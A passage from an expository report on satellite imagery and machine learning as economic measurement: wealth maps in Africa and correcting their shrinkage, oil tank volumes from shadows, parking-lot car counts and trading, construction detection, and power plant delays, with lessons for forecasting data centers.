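### Levels and changes across Africa

In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) worked on a larger scale, with DHS data on more than 500,000 households in 19,669 villages across 23 African countries. They trained one network on free daytime Landsat images with 30 m pixels and another on night lights, both to predict wealth directly, and combined the two in a final regression. This worked better than first training a network to predict night lights from daytime images, even with fewer than 1,000 villages to train on. To simulate a country without surveys,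 they predicted each country's wealth with a final regression fitted only to data from the other countries.

They tested change over time separately, partly with LSMS surveys that return to the same households:

| What the model predicted | Places held out | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Village wealth | Whole countries | 70% |
| District average wealth | Whole countries | 83% |
| Change in village wealth index | Villages | 15–17% |
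| Index of changes in assets, by village | Villages | 35% |
| Index of changes in assets, by district | Villages | up to 50% |

The model predicted wealth levels well, explaining at least half of the variation in each country. But a much simpler method, which gave each village the average wealth of places with similar night lights, did nearly as well, so only part of the accuracy is due to the network.

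Predicting changes in wealth required daytime images, since a network using only night lights explained less than 1% of the variation. The low figure of 15 to 17% also reflects weak ground truth. The average village's wealth changed by only 0.08 standard deviations between surveys, and each LSMS village average is based on about six households. As with yearly growth estimated from night lights, noise obscures such a small change, so no model could have scored much higher. The index in the last two rows of the table summarizes which assets households gained or lost. It is defined in a way that makes it vary more, so it is easier to predict, and the 35% isn't an improvement on the 17%.

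The DHS also shifts the published coordinates of rural villages by up to 10 km to protect privacy, so some images don't contain the village. Yeh and colleagues estimated that this lowers the measured R² by about 0.07. When they compared district averages with census data from eight countries, the survey matched the census only slightly better than the satellite estimates did.

A good ranking is enough for some decisions, such as choosing the poorer half of villages to receive government cash. The satellite estimates would put 81% of villages in the correct half, compared with 62% for a simple model based on brightness and 50% for a coin toss.

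### Poor villages look richer than they are

The predictions in wealth maps shrink toward the average, like the estimates described in the first section. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) measured this shrinkage in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. They trained networks on DHS surveys from 30 African countries, using a wealth scale from 0 to 100, and regressed the predictions for held-out villages on the surveyed values. The slope was 0.79, so a village 20 points poorer than average appears, on average, only about 16 points poorer, and one 30 points richer appears about 24 points richer.

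The amount of shrinkage depends on how well the model fits. When a model minimizes squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, which means that the covariance of prediction and truth equals the variance of the predictions. So

slope = var(prediction) / var(truth) = R²

The networks had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76, close to the slope of 0.79. Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) found in *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?* that images predict, on average, roughly half of the variation in ground measurements. For a typical variable, then, the slope would be about 0.5, and the map would show about half of the real gap between high and low places.

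Averaging over larger areas helps only a little, since the slope for district averages was 0.83. Any difference between groups shrinks too. If a program raises wealth by 5 points and the slope is 0.79, a map will show a gain of about 4 points.

One remedy is to add a penalty during training for bias within each fifth of the wealth distribution, as Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021) did in their study of electricity in Uganda, *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*. When Pettersson and colleagues trained their own networks with this penalty, the slope rose to 0.99 but the R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, meaning that group averages improved while individual predictions got worse.

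Anyone who has only the finished map can instead stretch it away from the average, as in the first section:

corrected value = (prediction − m) / k

where k is the slope and m the intercept, both estimated on held-out villages. In a simulation by Pettersson and colleagues, this cut the average error in estimated program effects from 0.48 to 0.05. At a slope of 0.79, the stretch makes random errors about 27% larger. Survey noise also makes the measured slope flatter than the real one, so dividing by it can overcorrect.

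Pettersson and colleagues prefer Tweedie's correction, which moves each prediction by an amount that depends on how densely other predictions cluster around it. They tested it on aid projects, comparing villages in districts that received a project with villages elsewhere, and it cut the average error from 0.69 to 0.57 points. The formula doesn't easily explain this improvement. With k set to 1, as in this test, the adjustments average out to zero within each group of villages, so they shouldn't change the gap between groups. The improvement probably comes from how they estimated the density, and the simple stretch is easier to trust.

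### Unseen countries, later years and single cities

Jean and colleagues found that models trained in one country often did almost as well in another, although models trained in the country itself always did better. Ratledge and colleagues found a larger loss in Uganda, where their network explained 63% of the variation in wealth among villages when its training data included the country and 50% when they didn't. Across Africa as a whole, the figure fell only from 63% to 61%, so an average over many countries can hide a poor result in the country of interest.

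There is less evidence on how well these models predict wealth in years they weren't trained on. Yeh and colleagues held out countries, but their training and test surveys both came from 2009 to 2016. A model that predicts next year's wealth has to work with new building materials and sometimes new sensors. The night-lights data Yeh and colleagues used switched from DMSP to VIIRS partway through, and they had to treat the two as separate inputs.

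Accuracy also depends on how much of the variation in wealth lies between city and countryside, because that part is easier to predict. Suppose that this gap accounts for half of all variation and that a model captures it perfectly. If the overall R² is 0.70, the model explains only 0.20 of the remaining 0.50, so its R² within cities and within the countryside averages 0.40. Yeh and colleagues' model could still distinguish richer from poorer places within each, but it separated the well-off from the poor better than the poor from the nearly poor. It also did somewhat worse where wealth varied a lot inside a village. Some researchers now work on single cities, such as Abbate, Gasparini and colleagues (2026), who estimated incomes in Buenos Aires.

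### Electricity lines in Uganda

Ratledge and colleagues used a wealth map to measure how the expansion of Uganda's electric grid affected wealth. The grid grew quickly in 2011 and 2012, but the DHS, their source of wealth data, visits different villages in each round. They filled in the missing years with estimates from a neural network trained on 27,174 clusters in 25 African countries, then compared places within 2 km of a new line with places that still had no grid access in 2016.

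The researchers removed household electrification from the wealth index and gave the network no night-light images. Otherwise, the network could have used electricity itself as a sign of wealth, which would have automatically produced an apparent effect of grid access on wealth. To estimate how the newly connected villages would have developed without the grid, they used matrix completion, which fills in the missing outcomes from patterns across all villages and years.

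Grid access raised village wealth by 0.22 units, or 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.37 units. With ordinary training, which causes more shrinkage, the estimate was 0.13 and the interval included zero, so whether the investment appeared to work depended on the training method. Experiments in Kenya had found that electricity had little effect on households. Ratledge and colleagues suggest that connecting a whole community may bring benefits, such as local jobs, that connecting single homes doesn't.

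### Errors that follow the thing studied

Removing shrinkage isn't enough if a map's errors are related to the investment itself. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, separate the two problems. If a map value equals a constant plus λ times the truth plus a leftover error u, and x is the investment, then

estimated effect = λ × true effect + cov(x, u) / var(x)

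The first term contains the shrinkage. When x is yes or no, the second term is the difference in average leftover error between places with and without the investment. For example, a model trained on few examples of roads in dense forest may predict too little forest near every road, and a study based on its map would overstate the damage roads do.

People can also cause such errors by adapting to the sensor. Brazil's government monitored deforestation with a system that missed clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. After the government blacklisted some municipalities, landowners there cut more small patches. The estimated reduction in deforestation from blacklisting was 0.50 percentage points using the government's data and 0.40 using finer images.

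Proctor, Carleton and Sum tested how common these problems are using 40,000 one-kilometer squares in the United States. They estimated 40 relationships between pairs of variables, such as income and road length, first from ground truth and then with a satellite prediction in place of one variable. The slope λ ranged from 0.47 for income to 0.9 for forest cover. The satellite-based estimates almost always had the right sign, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the ground-truth estimate less than a quarter of the time. Prediction errors related to the other variable caused most of the bias.

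Their remedy is multiple imputation. In places that have both a map value and a ground measurement, the analyst fits a regression that predicts the ground measurement from the map value and the study's other variables. For every other place, the analyst draws a plausible true value from that regression, including random error, and repeats the whole study on many such sets of draws. The estimate is the average of the results, and their spread adds to its margin of error. With 12,000 ground measurements, this reduced the median bias to 2% and raised the share of intervals containing the ground-truth estimate above 90%. When the satellite variable was the outcome, as wealth is in Uganda, the method needed about 500 measurements before it beat using the uncorrected map. It stopped helping when the measurements came from more than roughly 200 km away.

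In Uganda, the correction used 964 survey observations and raised the estimated effect of electricity from 0.225 to 0.405. The map had understated wealth in electrified communities, and λ was 0.56 despite the special training, probably in part because the penalty worked on the wealth distribution of all 25 countries, which leaves room for shrinkage within any one of them. The corrected estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.73 that includes the original 0.225. The DHS doesn't return to the same villages, so the correction also had to be estimated from differences between places and then applied to an estimate of change over time.

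Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, object that multiple imputation assumes villages with the same image are equally wealthy, on average, in the calibration sample and in the study. That assumption can fail when poverty is more common in one than in the other, even if poor villages look the same from above in both. They argue for relying instead on how villages of a given wealth look from above, because that relationship is more stable.

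### Correcting a map with five villages

Estimating an average is simpler than estimating an effect. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines many predictions with a few ground measurements and gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model. To estimate an average, the analyst takes the mean of the map and subtracts the map's mean error in the places measured on the ground.

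In a made-up example, a map gives a region of 1,000 villages an average wealth of 35 out of 100. Surveyors visit five villages chosen at random:

| Village | Map | Survey | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 15 | +9 |
| B | 30 | 27 | +3 |
| C | 28 | 24 | +4 |
| D | 41 | 45 | −4 |
| E | 37 | 34 | +3 |
| Average | 32 | 29 | +3 |

The corrected average is 35 − 3 = 32. The survey alone would give 29, but the map shows that the five villages are poorer than the region as a whole (32 compared with 35), and the correction accounts for this. The corrected average is also more precise. The surveyed values have a standard deviation of 11.2, which gives a standard error of 11.2/√5, or about 5.0. The map errors have a standard deviation of only 4.6, so the standard error falls to about 2.1. Five villages are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the ratio between the two standard errors would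 hold in a larger sample.

A poor map can make the estimate noisier than one based on the survey alone. The version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore multiplies every map value by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the map. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the survey alone. Small samples remain a problem, though. In Pettersson and colleagues' test on aid projects, prediction-powered inference with ground truth for 10% of the villages had an average error of 0.73 points, slightly worse than the uncorrected map's 0.69. It beat the other methods only with more survey data.

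Correcting the average does not remove the shrinkage either. Subtracting 3 from every village's estimate lowers A from 24 to 21, still well above its true 15, and moves D further from its true value.

Data center analysts could correct an estimate of total capacity in the same way, using a few campuses whose power they know from utility records. The method depends on choosing those campuses at random, but campuses with public records are unlikely to be typical.

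## Oil tanks and store parking lots

Night lights and wealth maps depend on statistical relationships that researchers estimate from past data. For an oil tank with a floating roof, researchers can instead use geometry to calculate the number of barrels inside from the length of a shadow. Car counts at stores fall in between, because a satellite image shows the cars directly but the link from cars to sales is statistical. Investors have bought tank and parking-lot data for years, and economists have studied how accurate the data were and who profited from them.

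### From a shadow to barrels

Oil companies often store crude in tanks whose roofs float on the oil, which reduces evaporation. As the oil drains, the roof sinks and the wall casts a wider crescent of shadow on it. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon and the shadow is s meters long in the direction of the sunlight, the depth of the roof below the rim is

d = s × tan θ

For a tank of radius r and wall height H, the volume of oil is then

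V = πr² × (H − d)

Take a tank 60 m across and 16 m high, with the sun at 40° and an 8 m shadow on the roof:

- depth of the roof: 8 × 0.839 = 6.7 m
- height of the oil: 16 − 6.7 = 9.3 m
- volume: π × 30² × 9.3 = about 26,300 m³
- at 6.29 barrels per cubic meter: about 165,000 barrels, or 58% of the tank's capacity

The wall also casts a shadow on the ground outside, here 16 / 0.839 = 19.1 m long. Dividing the inner shadow by the outer one gives the empty share of the tank, 8 / 19.1 = 0.42, so an analyst who can see both shadows doesn't need to know the sun's angle.

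A half-meter error in the shadow's length, about one pixel in a good commercial image, changes this estimate by about 7,500 barrels, or 2.6% of capacity. With the sun at 70°, the shadow would be only 2.4 m long, and the same error would change the estimate by about 24,000 barrels. Random errors like these mostly cancel across hundreds of tanks. An error in the wall height doesn't, but it also doesn't affect the estimated change from one week to the next, which is what oil traders mostly care about.

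The formula also assumes a camera directly overhead. *Points, Not Pixels* (Kaleem, Khan and Khan, 2026) measured the error this causes on computer-generated images of tanks, since public datasets of real tanks don't record where the roof was. The simple formula missed the fill level by about 2 percentage points when the camera was within 5° of vertical and by 14 points when it was 25° to 30° away. A version that allows for the camera's angle kept the average error at 1.0 to 1.3 points. The paper then applied its method to 6,558 real tanks in US aerial photographs. About half of the estimates passed tests of internal consistency, but there were no gauge readings to show how many were right.

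Clouds hide the shadow, and usable images of a site can be days apart. Radar works through cloud and can also measure the height of the roof. Villamil Lopez and Stilla (2021) explain in *Monitoring of Oil Tank Filling with Spaceborne SAR using Coherent Scatterers* that a floating-roof tank produces three bright arcs in a radar image: one at the foot of the wall, one near its top and one where the inner wall meets the roof. The distance between the first and last arcs gives the height of the roof, although the grain in radar images makes this harder to automate than measuring a shadow.

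Neither method works on a tank with a fixed roof, because the outside looks the same whether the tank is full or empty. ICEYE, a company that sells radar images, says it can measure only above-ground tanks with external floating roofs. Neither method can measure underground storage, such as the salt caverns of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. In *On The Potential of InSAR for Estimating Crude Oil Volume Changes*, Akiki, de Franchis and colleagues found that radar signals from fixed points on neighboring tanks shift with the amount of oil inside. They tested this on floating-roof tanks, where they could check the result against the roof. If the relationship also holds for fixed-roof tanks, this technique would cover part of what the other two methods miss.

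### Comparing satellite estimates with official stocks

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys companies that together hold at least 90% of the country's oil stocks. It asks for their stocks as of 7 a.m. on Friday and publishes the total at about 10:30 a.m. the following Wednesday. Companies that sell satellite estimates try to deliver them before that release. Fortune (2017) reported that traders were already using these estimates to see changes at Cushing, Oklahoma, before the government reported them. Cushing is the delivery point for the main US oil futures contract and held 14% of US stocks at the end of 2016.

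Most published claims about accuracy come from companies that sell the estimates. According to Sensors and Systems, Orbital Insight compared its US estimates with six years of EIA data and found a close match. Ursa Space's *Oil Storage Product Undergoes Big Expansion* reports a correlation of 0.99 with the EIA's figures for Cushing since 2020, and the company publishes its number on Mondays, two days before the EIA. As with night lights, a close match in levels is much weaker evidence of accuracy about changes. If stocks had a standard deviation of 10 million barrels, a correlation of 0.99 would still leave a typical error of about 1.4 million barrels after correcting for any constant bias. Many weekly changes at Cushing are smaller than that.

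Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon (2021), three economists with no data to sell, provide a more useful check. *Eye in the sky* studies how satellite estimates affect the value of government announcements, and its 2019 working paper version compares Orbital Insight's estimates of national oil stocks with the EIA's for 100 weeks in 2017 and 2018. The estimates differed from the EIA's by an average of 26 million barrels, or about 6% of stocks. National stocks usually change by only a few million barrels a week, so an error of this size would make the estimates useless to a trader unless most of it stayed the same from one week to the next. The economists also found that the error was almost 10 percentage points larger when skies over the main storage sites were completely cloudy than when they were completely clear.

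Outside the United States there is often no good official figure to compare with satellite estimates. Orbital Insight assumed that it was about as accurate in China as in the United States because it used the same satellites and software. This is reasonable for measuring a single tank, but it doesn't show that the firm had found all the tanks or knew which ones held crude. In Saudi Arabia, Ursa Space estimated that stocks in December 2018 were 5.5% higher than a year earlier, while JODI, an international database of oil statistics, showed a 16% fall. The prospectus of Aramco, the state oil company, also disagreed with JODI, most of all for 2016. This casts doubt on the JODI figures but doesn't prove that Ursa's estimate was right.

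Customers can test some of these claims themselves. Energy Aspects' *Kayrros Crude Oil Inventories* advertises more than eight years of "point in time" data, meaning that the vendor keeps each past version of the data for back-tests.

### Oil prices in cloudy weeks

If traders already know what the EIA is about to announce, the announcement shouldn't move the price of oil. But smaller price reactions after satellite data became available would be weak evidence that satellites caused the change, since other sources of information may have improved at the same time. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore used clouds, which block the satellites' view at random.

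They chose ten storage hubs, including Cushing and Houston, that together hold about a third of US oil stocks, and took hourly cloud records from the nearest airports. Because a satellite needs only one clear day to photograph the tanks, they counted a week as cloudy only if its clearest day, from Thursday to the following Tuesday, was cloudier than a high threshold. About a quarter of weeks met this definition. They then measured how the price of oil futures responded to the surprise in the EIA's figure, defined as the change in stocks minus the average change over the previous four weeks.

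The main period starts in 2014, when the US government first allowed companies to sell images sharper than 50 cm to private customers. The table gives the price change between 10:30 and 11:00 a.m. for a surprise increase in stocks of one standard deviation:

| Period | Clear weeks | Cloudy weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011, little satellite data | −0.43% | −0.31% |
| 2014–2018 | −0.05% | −0.51% |

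In the later period, the price response in clear weeks was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In cloudy weeks, the price responded about as strongly as it had before satellite data were common. Judging by option prices, traders also expected more variance in oil prices after cloudy days (14.3%) than after clear ones (12.8%), a gap that did not exist in 2007–2011.

The result probably doesn't come from weather affecting the oil market directly, for instance through demand for fuel. Mukherjee and colleagues found no relationship between their cloud measure and a range of economic and financial variables. The earlier period provides stronger evidence, because clouds would have affected demand then too, yet they made no significant difference to the price response. A more serious limitation is that the main result depends on about 65 cloudy weeks. It may also be out of date,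 as Orbital Insight was adding radar to its method by 2019, and clouds should matter less as estimates rely more on radar.

The economists repeated the test on Chinese manufacturing, which satellite images track much less closely. The firm SpaceKnow watches more than 6,000 industrial sites and uses signs such as inventories and transport to estimate the purchasing managers' index (PMI), a monthly survey of manufacturers. From 2014 to 2018 its estimates were off by 0.82 points on average, while the standard deviation of the PMI was only 0.79. Guessing the five-year average every month would probably have been slightly more accurate, with an average error of around 0.6 points. Much of SpaceKnow's error was a constant offset, which a user could correct. Chinese shares responded more to the official PMI in cloudy months (0.39% by 10 a.m., against 0.21% in clear ones), but the difference was not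 statistically significant. With only 60 months of data, the test might have missed a real effect.

An oil tank of a given size holds the same number of barrels every year, in any country, so nobody has to re-estimate the formula for converting size to barrels. Bricongne, Macalos and colleagues found in *Can satellites predict oil demand?* that satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, improve estimates of oil demand. But cleaner engines emit less of it per barrel, so the relationship between the readings and demand will change as countries replace their vehicles. Data center cooling fans are closer to the tank in this respect, because they must remove the heat that the chips produce.

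### Counting cars outside stores

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over parking lots to see how his stores were doing. In 2011 the firm RS Metrics began selling daily counts of parked cars from satellite images. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) uses the firm's counts for 44 large US retailers from 2011 to 2017, a total of 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores.

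They added up cars and parking spaces for each company and quarter, then compared the share of spaces filled with the share in the same quarter a year earlier, using only stores photographed in both quarters. At 1,210 Target stores in the third quarter of 2016, 156,977 cars in 595,340 spaces gave a fill rate of 26.4%, about 2% lower than the 26.9% of a year earlier.

Growth in the parking lots' fill rate predicted growth in sales at existing stores, even after controlling for the previous quarter's sales growth and the company's share price. When fill rate growth was one standard deviation (about 5%) higher, sales growth was 0.8 percentage points higher. By itself, fill rate growth accounted for only about 15% of the variation in sales growth. A decline in parked cars was nearly three times as strongly related to sales as an increase of the same size, so the measure was much better at revealing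 bad quarters than good ones.

Satellite images covered 58% of the average retailer's stores, could not show underground or multistory parking, and captured each lot at one moment between late morning and early afternoon. Car counts also don't measure online orders or how much each customer spends. As shopping moves online, a chain can lose parked cars and still gain sales, and a model fitted to the years before the shift would wrongly predict a bad quarter.

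### Who profited from the car counts

Even an imperfect prediction is worth money if other investors don't have it. Katona and colleagues simulated buying shares in the 25% of retailers with the best growth in fill rates and short selling the 25% with the worst. Short selling means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Over the three days around each company's earnings report, the shares bought beat comparable stocks by 1.66% and the shares sold short trailed by 3.10%. After fees for borrowing shares, the gap between the two was 4.73 percentage points. The sample has about 23 retailers per quarter, so each side of the trade would have held around six companies, too few to protect a fund from one unlucky report.

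Access to the data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If a fund paid $300,000 and earned 4.73% four times a year, it would need about $1.6 million on each side of the trade to cover that fee, before the cost of analysts and trading. Few individual investors could afford this.

Short sellers seem to have benefited most. For retailers with falling car counts, short selling rose sharply in the five trading days before the earnings report, while individual investors were buying the same shares. The public couldn't copy the short sellers, because data on short positions came out only twice a month and with a delay. Katona and colleagues also compared retailers covered by satellite data with similar-sized competitors, before and after coverage began. Short sellers became better at anticipating bad reports, and individual investors' purchases became a worse guide to results. The shares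 also cost more to trade, as the effective gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 19%.

This evidence is weaker than the oil study's, because data firms choose which retailers to cover, and those retailers may differ from their competitors in other ways. The method for identifying individual investors' trades is also unreliable, and it missed 65% of them in a separate experiment. Katona and colleagues got similar results with other versions of the method, but they caution against concluding that money moved directly from individuals to short sellers.

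*Is Information Risk Priced?* also uses cloud cover, this time over store parking lots, to measure the risk of trading against better-informed investors. It finds that retailers with more of this risk later had higher stock returns. Investors who can't see the images may be demanding a lower price to make up for their disadvantage.

The advantage from such data shrinks as more investors buy it. Retail share prices before earnings reports became noticeably more informative only after about three years of satellite coverage. Quartz noted that the opportunity had lasted for eight years, but expected it to disappear as the research became known and new firms drove down the price of images. Oil trading had gone further by 2014–2018, when an EIA announcement no longer surprised the market if skies had been clear enough for satellites to see the tanks. Trading did not make estimates from the tanks'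 shadows less accurate, so they would have been just as useful to a government that wanted to know how much oil another country held. But paying customers knew first, and the same may be true of the data center forecasts that firms now sell.

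## Building sites and power plants

New computing capacity starts as a building site, whereas oil tanks and store parking lots already exist when analysts begin watching them. An outsider has to find the site, judge how far along it is, estimate when it will open and then check that it is running. Researchers have tried each of these steps for ordinary buildings or power plants, so construction is the closest economic precedent for forecasting data centers.

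### Searching for building sites

US intelligence agencies receive more satellite images than their analysts can look at. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, set up a program called SMART (Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique) to automate part of the search. The program began with heavy construction. Its manager, Jack Cooper, told IARPA (2022) that automated search "won't ever be perfect" but could free analysts to concentrate on the most important places.

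Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, describe the task. An algorithm receives the boundary of a region and more than seven years of images, from 2014 to 2021. One region, near Dubai, covers about 400 square kilometers and contains over 250 building sites. The algorithm has to

1. outline every site larger than 8,000 square meters, a little more than a soccer field
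2. label the phase of work at each site on each date
3. predict when an unfinished site will be complete.

Factories, warehouses, power plants and apartment blocks count as heavy construction, but detached houses, golf courses and solar fields do not. The images come from satellites with different strengths:

| Satellite | Pixel size | Typical time between images |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 15–30 m | 15 days |
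| Sentinel-2 | 10 m for the sharpest bands | 5–10 days |
| WorldView | 0.3–0.5 m at best | 1–6 months |
| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day |

Annotators labeled 1,174 construction sites by hand as ground truth, with a median of 35 dated observations per site. They used four phases: no activity, site preparation, active construction and post-construction. The program had wanted more detailed phases, but annotators could not tell them apart reliably in the available images. Data center analysts need that detail, since a finished roof and a row of new chillers would both fall within "active construction".

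SMART scored the search with precision, the share of proposed sites that are real, and recall, the share of real sites that the algorithm finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a region has 100 real sites and an algorithm proposes 132, of which 50 are real, precision is 38%, recall is 50% and F1 is 43%. F1 does not account for area, so an algorithm could score well by drawing huge outlines. SMART therefore also measured the share of the empty land that false alarms covered. It measured the average number of days between the true and estimated dates on which a site entered a phase, and scored predicted completion dates the same way.

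The software company Kitware built one of the competing systems. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) reports its results on the search task using only free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. It averaged an F1 of 43.1% across 17 regions, ranging from 0 to 71%. False alarms covered an average of 2.5% of the empty land. In a region the size of the Dubai one, that would be about 10 square kilometers, enough for more than 1,200 sites of the minimum size.

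The same system does very well on another measure, giving a random pixel inside a construction site a higher score than a random pixel outside one 98% of the time. But nearly all land has no construction, so even a small error rate there produces many false sites. This problem would be worse in a search for data centers, which are much rarer than building sites in general.

An F1 of 43% may still be useful for a first pass. At a precision of 38%, a person would check between two and three proposals for every real site found, which is little work if each check takes a few minutes. Missed sites are a bigger problem, because nobody will look at them again. An analyst searching for new campuses should therefore set the threshold lower than the one that gives the best F1 and accept more false alarms.

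These scores also rely on hindsight, because each prediction by Greenwell and colleagues used 11 images, taken from up to three years before the date in question to up to three years after it. A building is much easier to recognize once it is finished, so the scores do not measure how soon the system would have noticed fresh ground clearing. Goldberg and colleagues left for future work tests in which images arrive a few at a time.

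*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the system, which works in two stages. It first searches whole regions at a resolution of 10 m, using one averaged image per satellite per year. It then examines each candidate site at 2 m and labels the phases of construction. It takes the start date from the first image labeled "site preparation" and the end date from the last one labeled "active construction". This second stage uses only one Sentinel-2 image a month, which limits the precision of both dates.

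Outside evaluators found that F1 scores for the search rose over 18 months, including in regions that the developers had never seen. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) reports, without giving figures, that its team exceeded the program's targets for detecting construction.

Labeling phases and predicting completion were harder, and both "remain as challenging problems" according to preliminary results from Goldberg and colleagues. One difficulty is that about 32,000 of the 59,000 labels are "active construction", so a program that always gave that answer would be right more than half the time without predicting any dates. In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), Ramirez, Overman and colleagues turned the SMART labels into questions and answers for training a language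 model that can read images. They hope such a model can identify, for example, that a finished building "is likely a data center", but their paper reports no final results.

### Counting new houses for official statistics

The US Census Bureau tried using satellite images to help estimate how many homes builders start each month. It publishes this figure on a fixed monthly deadline and normally estimates it from a survey. Field staff sample building permits, about one in 50 for small buildings, and phone each builder every month until construction begins. When a builder doesn't answer, staff have to drive to the site. In *A Blended Data Approach to Measuring Monthly Housing Starts*, Czaplicki, Shevlin and colleagues report an attempt to replace part of this work in Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas.

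For areas of heavy construction in those states, the Bureau ordered monthly images with 50 cm pixels. A neural network assigned every pixel to one of eight classes, including vegetation, excavation, foundation, framing and finished roof. Software then compared each plot with the month before. A change from bare land to excavation counted as a housing start, and a change from foundation to framing counted as work in progress.

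Much of the effort went into preventing false starts and gaps:

- A house under trees can look like vegetation in summer and like a new roof once the leaves fall. The team counted a jump from bare ground to a finished roof only if another house had started in the same square of about 150 m.
- Where clouds hid a square, the team filled in a number from its last clear image, then subtracted those houses when the square was next visible.
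- Images could be 20 to 42 days apart. If 33 days had passed between images and the month had 30 days, the team multiplied the count by 30/33.

Identifying the kind of building was harder than identifying its stage of construction. The network for stages scored about 0.85 and the one for building types 0.54, where the score is the area in which prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area that either covers. A new store can look much like a new house while both are still foundations. Data centers and warehouses are also hard to tell apart at that stage, before cooling equipment arrives.

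The Bureau published estimates for the 14 months from July 2024 to August 2025, combining satellite counts for the selected places with survey data for everywhere else. The combined estimates were on average 2% higher than estimates made with the same formulas from survey data alone, with single months ranging from 11% lower to 33% higher. They fell within the survey's 90% confidence interval in 11 of the 14 months. Compared with estimates from the survey's standard formulas, the average gap was 6%, and the combined estimates fell within the interval in 10 months.

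Czaplicki and colleagues concluded that the satellite-based estimates were plausible, which is fair, but the test was lenient. Both estimates used the same survey data for places without satellite coverage, so they agree more than two independent measurements would. The survey also has a wide confidence interval for an area of four states, because it was designed for larger regions. Nobody measured the error of the satellite counts.

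The U.S. Census Bureau stopped the series in September 2025. Buying sharp images of whole regions would have cost too much, and competition for satellite time might have left gaps in some months. Czaplicki and colleagues call the product discontinued in its current form and suggest combining coarser images with building permit data instead. The Bureau's web page describes it as "on pause" during work on better models.

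The cost depends on how much land the images cover. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the prices given in the first section, a year of monthly images would cost $450,000 for a county of 2,500 square kilometers and $900 for a campus of 5 square kilometers, although vendors often set a minimum order. It therefore makes sense to search for new sites with free images and buy sharp ones only for sites already on the list.

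Public records helped less than the team had expected. New addresses often weren't in any mapping database when construction began, so the team could not match permits to houses in the images. Land records were between a couple of months and more than a year out of date. A large campus is easier to match to its permits than one house among hundreds, but an analyst who uses land records to learn what a site is for could face the same delay.

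### How late power plants open

The best record of opening dates comes from power plants. US developers must report their planned plants to the Energy Information Administration (EIA) each year on form EIA-860. Starting 12 months before a plant's planned opening, EIA also asks for monthly updates on the plant's status and schedule, using form EIA-860M. EIA publishes the results in a monthly inventory of existing and planned generators, so anyone can see when a developer changed a date.

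Solar farms provide most of the published evidence on delays. The table shows how much planned solar capacity had its opening date pushed back. The annual averages and the peak come from EIA's *U.S. electric power sector reported fewer delays for new solar capacity projects* (2024). The last two rows come from pv magazine, which used EIA's inventory.

| Period | Share of planned solar capacity delayed |
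|---|---|
| 2022, average | 23% |
| December 2022, peak | 33% |
| 2023, average | 19% |
| July–September 2024 | 25% |
| July–September 2025 | 20% |

Delays add up to large errors in forecasts of total capacity. In the first half of 2022, developers opened 4.2 gigawatts of solar capacity, less than half of what they had planned for those months, according to EIA's *Utility-scale solar projects report delays* (2022). The gap was smaller in 2024, a record year for solar. Developers added about 31 gigawatts, 14% less than the 36 gigawatts they had expected at the start of the year, Utility Dive reported.

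Most of these delays are short, and EIA found that developers cancel less than 1% of planned solar capacity in a typical month. Many delays happen when a project is nearly built or already in testing. Satellite images can miss these delays, because a solar farm waiting for its final tests looks the same from above as one that is selling power.

In a simple model of construction delays, every project has a 20% chance each month of being postponed by one month. The remaining schedule then shrinks by an average of 0.8 months per month, so a project that its developer reports as 12 months away will open after an average of 12 / 0.8 = 15 months. Projects due after about mid-October would miss the year, and these are a fifth of the total if developers spread their opening dates evenly over the year. The actual shortfall in 2024 was a little smaller, so the model is somewhat too pessimistic, but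 it is much closer than assuming that every developer's date is right.

How late a power plant opens depends heavily on its technology, so a typical delay for solar farms can't be used to predict one for nuclear plants, or vice versa. A solar farm repeats the same small unit thousands of times, and a crew that has learned to install one row can install the next. Large plants built to a new design can be years late. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia were originally due to open in 2016 and 2017 but began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

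A project's stage matters even more. Before a US plant can connect to the grid, its developer has to apply to the grid operator and wait in a queue while engineers study the effect on the network. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 19% of the projects that applied from 2000 to 2018, representing 14% of the capacity, were operating by the end of 2023. By contrast, a solar project on EIA's list would have an 89% chance of surviving a full year at a cancellation rate of 1% a month.

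Both figures can be right because they describe projects at different stages. Developers often apply for several possible sites and keep the best one, so a place in the queue is weak evidence that a project will be built. By the time the planned date is less than a year away, most of the weak projects have dropped out. An analyst who counts data center announcements, power requests and half-built halls together would therefore mix projects with very different chances of completion.

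### Why past outcomes beat the builder's date

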